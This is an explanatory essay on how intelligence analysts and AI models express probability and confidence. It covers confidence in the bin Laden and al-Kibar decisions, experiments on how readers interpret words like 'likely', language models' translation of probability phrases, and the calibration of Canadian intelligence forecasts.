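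Their method has limits, some of which they point out. It applies to yes-or-no questions, but not to quantities such as the number of weapons a country owns, where the president needs to see the range of possible numbers. It also fails if the advisers have seen different evidence. Suppose two analysts both start with a 5 percent chance that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 percent. Their average is 35 percent, but someone who knew both facts should give a higher probability than either analyst. If the two facts are independent signs of an attack, Bayes' rule gives about 84 percent.

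Choosing the weights is harder. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the Red Team, because it had been told to be skeptical, and perhaps also to the team leader, because he had spent a long time on the hunt. They want analysts to settle such questions before the meeting, possibly by having a colleague whose only job is to combine the estimates. They concede that any method of rating experts will be subjective and contentious. The arithmetic is objective once somebody has chosen the weights, but Obama's advisers could have argued about the weights for just as long as they argued about bin Laden.

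The argument also applies to verbal estimates. If "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, a reader without further information should treat it as 67.5 percent. The result is worse at the bottom of the scale. If "remote" means zero to 10 percent, a reader should treat it as 5 percent, although the analyst may have meant one in a million. Friedman and Zeckhauser had nuclear war in mind, but a safety team that called an AI catastrophe "remote" would leave its readers with the same problem.

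### Two coins

If the width of a range makes no difference to a choice between acting and not acting, confidence needs some other use, which an example with two coins can illustrate. People have tossed the first coin many times, and it landed heads half the time. Nobody has tossed the second, which comes from a maker of trick coins and could favor either side by any amount. For both coins, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is 50 percent.

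Statisticians describe such beliefs with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where the estimated chance of heads is a/(a + b). Each new head adds one to a, and each new tail adds one to b. The untested coin is Beta(1, 1), which treats every bias as equally plausible. The tested coin is Beta(50, 50), the belief of someone who started at Beta(1, 1) and then saw 49 heads and 49 tails. After three heads in a row, the estimates are

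tested coin: 53/103 ≈ 51%
untested coin: 4/5 = 80%

A confidence label indicates which coin the 50 percent refers to. To see how useful this is, suppose a gambler can take or decline an even-money bet of $100 that the next toss is heads. At 50 percent, the bet has an expected value of zero with either coin. Now suppose the gambler can watch three test tosses before deciding.

| Heads in three test tosses | New estimate, tested coin | New estimate, untested coin |
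|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 51% | 80% |

With the untested coin, all four results are equally likely. The gambler declines the bet after zero or one head, expects to win $20 after two and expects to win $60 after three, so the test tosses are worth $20 on average. With the tested coin, they are worth about 74 cents. Someone who knew only that the probability of heads was 50 percent for both coins could not tell whether to pay $10 for the test.

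Confidence can also matter to a gambler who cannot wait. The probability of two heads in a row is about 25 percent with the tested coin but 33 percent with the untested one, because a first head from the untested coin makes a second more likely. The argument from urns holds for a single gamble, but a series of gambles that depend on the same unknown can lose together. Copies of an AI model that share an undiscovered flaw can likewise fail together, and a developer who knows only the average chance of failure will underestimate the chance of many failures at once.

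### Confidence as the chance of changing one's mind

Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed in 2013 that analysts express confidence as "responsiveness", meaning how far an estimate might shift within a stated time as new information arrives. They illustrated it with three briefings that Obama might have heard in April 2011. Each starts with a 70 percent chance that bin Laden is in the compound and then describes what the estimate could be a month later. The values in the table below are based on invented stakes, in which a raid is worth 100 if he is there and −150 if he is not, and not raiding is worth 0.

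| Where the estimate could stand in a month | Value of raiding now | Value of deciding in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 25 | 25 |
| 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in twenty) | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100% (35 chances in 100), 70% (50 in 100) or 0% (15 in 100) | 25 | 47.5 |

In the first briefing, waiting gains nothing, because no result would make the raid a bad choice. In the last briefing, waiting is worth 22.5, so the president should wait only if the expected loss from delay is no greater than that. Delay was risky because every week gave bin Laden another chance to notice the surveillance and leave.

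In all three briefings the possible future estimates have to average 70 percent, because an analyst who expects the estimate to rise should already have raised it. A supervisor can use this to check whether an analyst's statements about the present and the future are consistent, which isn't possible when the analyst reports only "moderate confidence".

An estimate's responsiveness to new information depends on what the agency can still find out as well as on what it already knows. If an untested coin is locked in a safe, the estimated chance of heads will stay at 50 percent, however little anyone knows about the coin. By spring 2011 the agencies had tried nearly every way of identifying the people in the compound. Their evidence was still circumstantial, so most analysts would have called their confidence low or moderate, yet the estimate was unlikely to move much. An official who heard "low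 confidence" might have waited for better information that was unlikely to come.

### Three meanings of one word

Friedman and Zeckhauser divided confidence further because an estimate based on weak evidence is not always easy to change. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* keeps responsiveness as one meaning of confidence and adds two others that people may have in mind.

Confidence can refer to the reliability of the available evidence, or how far a judgment rests on facts about the case at hand instead of on what the analyst believed beforehand. A doctor can tell a patient that she very probably doesn't have a rare disease simply because so few people have it. After a long series of negative tests, the doctor can say the same thing without relying on that prior belief. Confidence can also refer to the range of reasonable opinion, or how far apart informed people's views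 could be. Climate scientists may base their forecasts on detailed simulations and still reach different results because they use different models, so the range of opinion is wide even though the evidence is extensive.

In 2013 Friedman and Zeckhauser thought that only responsiveness should influence a decision much, but their later paper gives the other two meanings of confidence a role in ethics and politics. American courts exclude hearsay, even though it might make a juror more certain, because the state is supposed to have proper evidence against people it imprisons. Most criminal juries also have to be unanimous. A government that wants to bomb another country may face similar demands, whatever the estimated probability. The later paper also treats open disagreement as useful, because Obama's question about the gap between 95 and 60 percent led Morell to explain it. A single figure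 prepared in advance could have hidden that gap.

Their best example concerns al-Kibar, a site in Syria where reports in 2007 indicated that the government was building a nuclear reactor. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalls telling President George W. Bush that the site was part of a weapons program: "Of course it is." But his analysts could find no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead, so he could give the judgment only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike. (Israel destroyed the site later that year.)

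In this case President Bush received a near-certain judgment with a low confidence rating, and the rating affected what he did. But he had reason to wait even if the evidence had been excellent, because the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon and the agencies could keep watching it. Friedman and Zeckhauser also first say that the analysts had no reliable evidence for their claim, then a few pages later that the analysts had more reliable evidence than in the bin Laden case. Perhaps they mean evidence about the building in one place and evidence about a wider program in the other. If two specialists can switch between these meanings without saying so, a busy reader will not be able to tell from a "low confidence" label which one is meant.

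### Two experiments

To find out whether these distinctions matter to officials, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College in August 2016. Most were American military officers, about a third came from civilian agencies, and 12 percent were officers from other countries. The response rate was 88 percent, very high for a survey of this kind.

Each official read about three proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and restrictions on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. In the rescue scenario, officials read that there was either a 60 or a 75 percent chance that the hostages were in a certain compound. They also read that the analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, that they disagreed significantly or minimally, and that further investigation could or would not substantially change their assessment. The researchers assigned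 each version at random. Officials rated, on seven-point scales, whether leaders should approve the plan, whether they should gather more information first, whether acting would be ethically problematic, and whether it would be hard to defend in public.

The probability and all three kinds of confidence affected the answers, each of them on at least two of the four scales. On support for action, the effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the others passed it. Responsiveness had twice as much effect on willingness to delay as on any other answer, as the theory predicted. The researchers did not expect disagreement among analysts to affect willingness to delay as much as it did:

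| Average support for gathering more information (1 to 7) | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree minimally | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials wanted to wait if the estimate could change, whether or not the analysts agreed. If it was unlikely to change, they were more willing to act, but mainly when the analysts agreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this a sensible two-step rule. A less flattering possibility is that careful officials simply tend to ask for more information, since the average is above the midpoint of the scale even in the bottom right cell, where more work would add almost nothing.

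The second experiment tested whether people can produce such ratings, not just read them. A thousand members of the public, recruited online, each answered ten of twenty forecasting questions, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. (The paper dates the survey to June 2017, presumably a mistake for 2016, since the events had already happened by then.) For each forecast, they gave a probability and then rated, on five-point scales, how well they could defend it with reliable information, how far reasonable people could differ, and how much further study could change their answer.

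They gave the same rating on all three scales only 17 percent of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings differed by three points or more. The pattern of differences also depended on the question. On Clinton's chances, people thought they had plenty of reliable evidence and that further study would not change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree. On whether the leader of al-Qaeda would be killed or captured that year, they said they had unusually little evidence.

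So untrained people can tell these ideas apart, and officials respond to them. But the War College group read full sentences about evidence, disagreement and future change, not the words "high", "moderate" or "low", so the experiment supports explaining confidence more than labeling it. Neither experiment checked whether the forecasts that people called unlikely to change did in fact change less.

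### A distinction without a difference?

The skeptical view appears in the title of a 2024 paper by Levine, *Probability or Confidence, a Distinction Without a Difference?* The coin example can be used to support this view, because the tested and untested coins differ only in how likely the estimate is to change and by how much, which is itself a matter of probability. Even people who insist on the distinction tend to define confidence as a kind of likelihood. A Saylor Academy course text, for example, calls the two concepts "very different" and then describes confidence as the likelihood that something is "mucking up the process" behind an estimate.

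The skeptic is right that confidence is made of probabilities, but they are probabilities of something other than the claim being judged. "There is a 70 percent chance that he is in the compound" and "there is a 50 percent chance that we will know for certain within a month" are separate claims, and neither follows from the other. An official who must make a single decision today, with no way to hedge or find out more, can ignore the second claim. But it matters to most officials, because they can wait, hedge or find out more, and it matters for the same reason to a company deciding whether to release an AI model now or test it for another month.

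A sharper objection comes from the US intelligence agencies' own college, in a paper written in 2019 (National Intelligence University, 2024). Using invented examples, the paper calls it plausible for analysts to have moderate confidence that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, but "nonsensical" for them to have low confidence that it "almost certainly" will.

If low confidence means that the estimate could easily collapse, the college is nearly right, because future estimates must average out to the present one. If today's estimate is p, the chance that new information will bring it down to 50 percent or lower is at most 2 × (1 − p). For an estimate of 70 percent that limit is 60 percent, so the analysts could easily change their minds. For 95 percent, the bottom of "almost certainly", it is 10 percent. An analyst therefore cannot consistently say "almost certainly" and also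 think there is one chance in three of soon being at even odds.

But low confidence can also mean that analysts have little evidence about the case itself, and then the pairing makes sense. The author of the Saylor text thinks it "very likely" that the New England Patriots will win their next game, while admitting to being no expert and not even knowing the opponent. The estimate relies on the team's usual record. *Learning with Confidence* (2025) has a formal version of this kind of case, in which a weight α, between 0 and 1, expresses how far to trust a new report:

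new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × (belief if the report is true)

Suppose analysts are already 97 percent sure of a claim, and a dubious source, with an α of 0.1, tells them the same thing. They end up 97.3 percent sure, so they have learned the claim with low confidence but still think it almost certain.

The college's example sounds absurd mostly because it predicts an invasion. Countries rarely invade each other on any given day, so an analyst would need strong evidence to write "almost certainly will invade tomorrow", and an analyst with strong evidence would not report low confidence. The opposite prediction would be reasonable for most pairs of countries: "Sylvania almost certainly will not invade tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment, because we have no sources there." Reassuring claims about AI often have the same form. A developer may think a model is very unlikely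 to do something terrible because no earlier model has, without having examined this one closely. A rule against combining a near-certain estimate with low confidence would stop the developer from disclosing how little it had examined the model.

### When the same evidence counts twice

National Intelligence University also objects that the factors behind one rating, whether probability or confidence, are "equally important for the other". An analyst who gets better sources will change both the estimate and the confidence in it, so readers may wonder what the separate confidence rating is for.

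Probability and confidence are different measures, even though the same evidence affects both. The probability estimate depends on the balance of the evidence, while confidence depends largely on the amount. In the coin example, every toss counts toward both the estimate, a/(a + b), and the amount of evidence, a + b. The first 98 tosses of the tested coin left its estimate at 50 percent but raised its evidence count from 2 to 100. Three heads raised the untested coin's estimate from 50 to 80 percent but its count only from 2 to 5.

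The main danger is that readers will discount an estimate twice for the same weakness. Suppose an analyst would put the chance of a border closure in Northland at 90 percent if the official who reported the plan is reliable and at 50 percent if he isn't, and thinks the two equally likely. The analyst writes down 70 percent, which already accounts for the doubt about the source. If the report adds "low confidence, because we cannot confirm the official's access", a reader may well lower the 70 to 60, much as a literal reader of Kent's "we believe it is likely" would have multiplied two doubts together. Friedman and Zeckhauser insist that a confidence level should not, in itself, change how a reader sees the odds. The analyst could prevent some of this double discounting by writing that the estimate already allows for the doubtful source.

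### Using confidence to set the estimate

In November 2026 a methodologist at Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, proposed deliberately linking confidence to probability. Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, wants to stop analysts from becoming so absorbed in the details of a case that they neglect the base rate (how often the outcome happens in comparable cases). Under the proposed rule, analysts start from the base rate and adjust it toward their own estimate for the case, moving further the more confident they are. They rate their confidence on the quantity and quality of the evidence, their expertise in the field and how predictable the subject is. The customer receives a single probability.

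Jackisch presents this as a working rule for analysts, not as new mathematics. The simplest way to write such a rule is as a weighted average:

estimate = base rate + c × (analyst's view − base rate)

Here c runs from 0, for no confidence, to 1. This example uses invented weights of 0.25 for low confidence, 0.5 for moderate and 0.75 for high. Suppose governments in disputes like Northland's have closed the border 20 percent of the time, and the analyst, after reading the official's report, thinks the chance is 80 percent. The estimate is 20 + 0.25 × 60, or 35 percent, with low confidence, 50 percent with moderate confidence and 65 percent with high confidence. On the American scale, the same report and opinion would produce "unlikely", "roughly even chance" or "likely", depending only on the confidence rating.

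The same formula applies to the coins. The starting estimate is 50 percent, and three heads in three tosses would, taken alone, give 100 percent. For the untested coin, the new tosses get a weight of 3/5, so the estimate rises to 80 percent. For the tested coin, they get a weight of 3/103, so it rises to only 51 percent. With coins, the weights follow from the number of tosses. An intelligence analyst has to judge the weights and also choose the comparable cases, and that choice can change the answer just as much. Border disputes at least have a long history, but for a new kind of AI system, people could argue for very different base rates, or for none.

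This rule also differs from the American and British standards in that confidence describes the analyst's own view of the case rather than the final estimate. An analyst who knows nothing special about Sylvania would have low confidence in any personal view and would report the base rate, which might be extremely stable.

That makes it risky to publish the combined number alone. An estimate of 35 percent could come from an analyst who puts the chance of closure at 80 percent with low confidence, or from one who puts it at 40 percent with high confidence, since 20 + 0.75 × 20 is also 35. In the first case, a second source who confirmed the plan might raise the analyst's confidence to high and the estimate to 65 percent. The official with the convoys would want to hear about that source before signing a year's contract with a shipping firm.

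## Experiments on how readers understand probability words and numbers

An analyst who writes that Northland will "likely" close its border may have 70 percent in mind, but the official with the convoys sees only the word and has to guess the number. Since 1964, researchers have asked thousands of people, including several hundred intelligence or military officials, what numbers they think such words mean. As groups, people mostly rank the words in the right order and roughly agree on the meaning of a few. But many readers never look up the official definitions, even when they are one click away, so a number helps most when it appears next to the word.

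### What intelligence staff thought the words meant

For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), Wark sent a questionnaire to analysts at the State Department, DIA and five CIA offices, and a shorter one to policy staffs at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The 240 analysts and 63 policy officers who replied gave each expression a percentage in steps of ten, or marked that no number would fit. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70 percent of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one.

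Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. These are some that did and some that failed:

| Expression | Most common answer (analysts / policy officers) | Share within 10 points (analysts / policy officers) |
|---|---|---|
| almost certainly | 90 / 90 | 99% / 94% |
| probably | 75 / 70 | 90% / 86% |
| unlikely | 20 / 20 | 80% / 79% |
| believe | 70 / 70 | 55% / 54% |
| possibly | 50 / 50 | 53% / 51% |
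| serious possibility | 60 / 70 | 49% / 55% |

Analysts' answers for "serious possibility," the phrase from the Yugoslavia estimate, ranged from about 25 to 95 percent and clustered around two different values. Verbs such as "believe" and "might" also failed to convey a consistent probability, although they were common in estimates.

Wark's test for consensus was lenient, since two analysts could both count as agreeing on "probably" while one meant 65 percent and the other 85. He also suspected that people who disliked putting numbers on words had thrown the questionnaire away. In his tables, policy officers assigned lower probabilities than analysts to only a handful of phrases, such as "highly likely" (80 percent against 90), though he reported the difference as consistent. For most of the other phrases, the two groups' most common answers were the same.

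Charts of a later survey of NATO officers often show Kent's ranges behind the officers' answers. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, trace the survey to a handbook by Barclay. Such charts show clearly how widely the answers varied. But the officers never had to follow Kent's table, so an answer outside his ranges shows a different use of the word, not necessarily a mistake.

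### Climate reports and a table that few readers open

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines its probability words in a table. "Likely" means a chance above 66 percent, "very likely" above 90, "unlikely" below 33 and "very unlikely" below 10. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the words that way. They showed people eight sentences from the panel's reports, two for each of the four terms, and asked for the lowest and highest probabilities the authors might have intended, and for a best estimate. Their largest survey included more than 11,000 people in 24 countries.

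Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) report in *Verbal probabilities* that people in that survey who had a link to the table opened it only one time in eight. Their best estimates fell inside the panel's range 27 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for people who saw the range in brackets after the word. In a separate study by the same group, the figures were 21 percent with no table, 19 percent with the table and 30 percent with brackets, so the table did not help. Readers in that study put "likely" at 54 percent on average and "unlikely" at 44 percent, so a reader with those averages in mind would see little difference between the two words.

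The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, interprets this research slightly more favorably and says that having a table available helps readers a little. It also notes that readers overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones.

Some of the confusion comes from the IPCC's own definitions. Its "likely" has no upper limit, so it includes everything that "very likely" covers, which few readers would guess. Readers' politics and beliefs about climate change also affected the numbers they gave. Strong opinions about AI may similarly affect how people interpret a developer's "unlikely", though none of these studies tested that.

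### Fitting the bands to the readers

If readers won't learn the definitions, an organization could instead choose definitions that match what readers already think. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, worked out how to do this. They took the answers of about 340 Americans per word, who had given the lowest, best and highest probability (L, B and U) that each word brought to mind without any context. From these they calculated how well any probability x fits the word for that person, on a scale from 0 to 1:

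fit = (x − L)/(B − L) between L and B, and (U − x)/(U − B) between B and U

If someone takes "likely" to mean at least 50 percent, ideally 70 and at most 90, a chance of 60 percent has a fit of 0.5 because it is halfway between 50 and 70. Averaging the fits across participants gives one curve per word, and the border between two neighboring words is where their curves cross.

| Term | IPCC definition | Band from readers' usage |
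|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |
| likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues then checked the new bands against the best estimates of British and Australian readers of the climate sentences. About 43 percent of the estimates fell inside the new bands, compared with 27 percent in Britain and 25 percent in Australia for the IPCC's own bands. (Either the Australian 25 percent or its confidence interval must be misprinted, because the interval runs from 29 to 38 percent.) This is a real gain, but even bands built to suit readers missed more than half of the estimates, because readers differ too much from one another. And because four words had to cover the whole scale, "likely" now starts at 40 percent, which is too low for a careful writer to accept.

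Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts, using 34 Canadians to set the bands and 27 Britons to test them. The British analysts' readings fell inside the fitted bands 79 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the American bands and 56 percent for those of Britain's Defence Intelligence. The researchers conclude that their bands are easier to understand than the official ones.

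The conclusion about the American bands depends on two terms. None of the British readings of "remote chance" fell in the American band of 1 to 5 percent, and only 12 percent of those for "almost certain" fell between 95 and 99. Without these two terms, the American bands scored 81 percent, slightly better than the fitted ones. The method may also have lowered the American bands' score. The Canadians rated each word against 0, 10, 20 percent and so on, and the Britons did a similar task. Few answers on such a scale can fall between 1 and 5, whatever the analyst thinks.

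The Canadian analysts, professionals taking an intermediate intelligence course, used "remote chance" and "very unlikely" almost interchangeably. On average, they took "remote chance" to mean 28 percent and "very unlikely" to mean 25.5 percent. The American standard puts them in the opposite order, with "remote chance" ending at 5 percent and "very unlikely" starting there. This finding is more worrying because a reader of a report about a rare disaster needs that boundary more than any other.

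### Printing the number beside the word

Wintle and colleagues ran the most direct test of ICD 203. They recruited 924 volunteers, more than half of them Australian and only 3 percent American, and showed them eight sentences from real US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". A control group saw only the words. Of the other readers, some could click a link to the official table, some could hover over the word to see its probability band, and some saw the band in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

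Each reader gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the authors meant. Wintle and colleagues scored each reader by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total span of the two. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" was 5 to 20 percent. A reader who took it to mean 1 to 15 percent had an overlap of 10 points out of a total span of 19, and scored 53 percent.

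Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this method penalizes precision. If someone reads "likely" as 60 to 75 percent, that range is entirely within the official 55 to 80 percent, but the person scores only 60. Mandel and Irwin reanalyzed the data by measuring what share of each reader's own range lay inside the official band, which gives that person a score of 100.

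| What readers had | Average overlap (Wintle and colleagues) | Average overlap (Mandel and Irwin) | Best estimate inside the band (Wintle and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| pop-up band | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| band in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The formats rank in nearly the same order under both methods. Best estimates fell within the band about 5 percentage points more often with a linked table and 23 points more often with brackets. Only 47 percent of the people with a link opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two sentences out of eight. Their overlap on the original measure was 44 percent, which is higher than 39 percent but still far below the overlap with brackets. Even that figure may overstate the table's benefit, since people who click are probably already more careful readers.

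Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely" in every format. On average, they put it at 29 percent when they read it in a report and at 22 percent when they saw it alone, which is close to the 20 percent that Wark's analysts had chosen half a century earlier. ICD 203 lets analysts use the word for chances as high as 45 percent, which is nearly even and higher than an official would expect from the word.

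The success of the brackets should be given less weight than it first suggests. Wintle and colleagues asked participants what the writers meant by "likely", and the group with brackets could read the answer next to the word. The result shows that people take in a number when it is in front of them, but not that they will remember it two pages later when deciding whether to reroute a convoy.

Mandel and Irwin also think brackets can mislead. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack between 75 and 85 percent. The standard has no such band, so the analyst writes "likely (55–80%)". The reader assumes that someone studied this attack and thought the chance could be as low as 55 percent, when the band only defines the word "likely". The analyst could avoid the problem by dropping the word and giving the actual range, 75 to 85 percent.

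*Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) compared probability words and numbers among experts and nonexperts, and *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2023) compared them among 1,202 people recruited online. The online participants read an invented intelligence assessment that used NATO's probability scale in words, numerical ranges or both. Both formats with numbers produced better agreement with the scale than words alone.

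*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment in which words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. An official who hears that an attack is "unlikely" may take it as advice to do nothing, which the analyst may prefer not to give. "A 30 percent chance of an attack" leaves the decision with the official. Kent had the same worry about "improbable".

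### The fear of false precision

The agencies knew words were vague when they chose them. Dhami and Mandel (2021) found in *Words or numbers?* that, after the Iraq war, virtually all intelligence organizations that set rules for communicating probability adopted a list of words tied to numerical ranges. Like PHIA, American officials have said they prefer words because bare numbers look too precise. The National Intelligence Council warned in a 2007 estimate on Iraq that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". DIA, which had once used percentages, told its analysts in 2015 that it "does not condone" them.

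*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers create an illusion of rigor. If they do, officials who receive them should approve risky plans more quickly, give the analysts' opinion too much weight, or be less interested in waiting for more information.

The researchers gave 208 officials at the National War College and 1,458 members of the public online three invented decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Another 199 officials at Air University saw only the rescue. Participants were randomly assigned to read probabilities as either words ("it is likely that the hostages are at the compound") or percentages ("there is a 65 percent chance"). They then rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported the plan and how much they wanted to wait for more information.

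All three predictions failed. At Air University, average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and willingness to wait rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The online group was also more cautious with numbers. At the War College, numbers had no clear effect on support across the three decisions combined (a drop of 0.10 points, p = 0.49), but support fell by almost a point in the version of the rescue most like the one at Air University.

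Numbers may not be what made people cautious, however. The researchers turned "likely" into 65 percent, and the readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment put it at about 73. They turned "very likely" into 80, and Ho and colleagues' British analysts put it at about 83. The chance of a successful rescue is the chance that the hostages are there times the chance of getting them out:

numbers: 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%
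words, as readers usually take them: 0.73 × 0.83 ≈ 61%

The version with numbers also gave the raid a 35 percent chance of harming civilians, while the version with words called such harm "unlikely", which most readers take to mean less than 35 percent. Officials who saw numbers were therefore probably judging a worse plan. This would explain at least part of why numbers reduced support, a question Friedman and colleagues leave open. The result still counts against a strong illusion of rigor, which should have raised support despite the worse plan.

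A second experiment tested people's own probability estimates. Officials at the War College and 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions about foreign policy, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Roughly half of each group gave percentages, and the rest chose from seven probability words. To compare the two formats fairly, the researchers converted all answers to the same set of values before calculating Brier scores.

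In this experiment, officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who used words. Among the public, the gap was 11 percent. Other ways of converting the words to probabilities reduced the gap for officials to between 6 and 11 percent. People who used percentages chose values near 0 and 100 much more often, and those extreme answers account for the difference. Most of it came from the least accurate estimators. Among people with better than median scores, those who used words and those who used percentages did equally well.

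The agencies were therefore partly right to worry. Numbers did not make readers reckless, but they did lead some writers to express more certainty than they could justify. This seems fixable, because Friedman and colleagues cite evidence that an hour of probability training can markedly reduce overconfidence. Professional analysts, who face more scrutiny than survey volunteers, may also be less overconfident to begin with. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added figures such as "1/10" to its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Its members resisted at first but got used to it.

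None of these experiments can show whether readers understood the probability a writer meant, because none recorded what the writer meant. Wintle and colleagues took their sentences from real reports, but they compared readers' interpretations with the official band rather than with the analyst's intended meaning. If the analyst meant 78 percent by "likely" and the reader understood 57, the test would count a perfect match because 57 falls within the official band. The studies also left out people who had learned one agency's habits by reading its reports for years, and no participant faced the consequences of a decision. They tested no phrases for chances of one in a thousand or less, so a developer who wants to describe a very small risk of catastrophe in words can't rely on them.

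### Language models as readers and writers

Researchers now use language models to draft and summarize reports, so a model may convert a probability from a number to a word and back without a person choosing either. Tang and colleagues compared answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama 2 models and the Chinese model ERNIE-4 with those of 123 people in an earlier survey. The models estimated the probability of the event described in sentences such as "They will probably launch before us," which covered 17 different probability phrases.

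In the 2024 version of the paper, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. The study was later published in *npj Complexity*, and *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* (Ballon, 2026), the university's account of it, gives the figure as 13 of 17. People took "likely" to mean roughly two chances in three, while GPT-4 often answered closer to four in five. GPT-4 and people agreed on "almost certain" and "about even". GPT-3.5, the older and less capable model, was closer to people overall.

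GPT-3.5's typical answer for "we doubt" differed by 65 points depending on whether the question was in English or Chinese, and GPT-4's differed by 40, perhaps because a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". When GPT-4 chose phrases to describe sets of measurements, it did better than random guessing but often kept the same phrase when the data justified a stronger one.

The models tested are now old, and the comparison also has weaknesses. Tang and colleagues describe the 123 people as recruited through social media in one place and as undergraduates in another. Also, when a model is asked for the probability of an event, its answer combines its interpretation of the probability word with its own estimate of how likely the event is. Other research has found that models give the same word a higher number when they rate the statement as true.

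In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models about eleven probability expressions without any surrounding sentence. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as well as small models such as Mistral-7B. As a group, they put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but rated most of the others higher than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent and people at about 37 percent.

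If a model uses "unlikely" where a reader would use a word that implies a higher chance, the reader will underestimate the risk. Petridis and colleagues suspected that such gaps are larger for negative words than for positive ones, but their test of this was inconclusive. They asked each question ten times in the same wording, and their human figures come from studies much older than the models.

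In another experiment, a model received a probability, chose a word for it, and then, in a separate conversation, converted the word back into a number. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

| Model | Average error after the round trip (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
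| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

For the best of these models, the loss is smaller than the width of most ICD 203 bands. The two at the bottom of the table did worse than a model that ignored the question. A company that uses a small, cheap model to summarize risk reports could lose most of the information in every probability the model converts. Even GPT-5.5 could convert words consistently but assign them different probabilities than its readers do.

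The words a model chooses to describe its own answers can also mislead readers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer test questions and add phrases such as "probably". They gave each phrase the value that people assign to it and checked whether wrong answers came with more doubtful words. The phrases distinguished right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. They did worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where wrong answers tended to come with more confident words. Duan and colleagues could improve the match between phrases and accuracy by fitting a separate set of values to each model, in effect giving each model its own probability table.

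## Checks of intelligence estimates against what happened

Even a reader who understands "likely" exactly as the analyst meant it can be misled if the events that analysts call likely seldom happen. Few researchers have had a long enough record to check this, and those who did got very different results. Canadian analysts were underconfident, American analysts were sometimes far too confident, and officials who answered survey questions without preparation were badly overconfident. The results differ partly because the researchers obtained their numbers in different ways.

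### Canadian forecasts that came with numbers

The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes strategic assessments for the Canadian government. From March 2005 to December 2011, analysts in its Middle East and Africa division gave the forecasts in their internal reports probabilities out of ten, and left the numbers out of the finished versions. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts. Because they had the analysts' own numbers, they didn't have to guess what probability a word stood for. In one forecast, an analyst gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

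Two experts from outside the division decided which events had happened. They worked on separate sets of forecasts, but both coded the same 50 as a check and agreed on 90 percent of them.

The analysts did very well. They put 94 percent of the forecasts on the right side of 50 percent, and their Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) was 0.074. It breaks down as

0.016 (reliability) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074

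Someone who gave every event the same average probability would have scored 0.240, so the analysts removed more than two thirds of that error.

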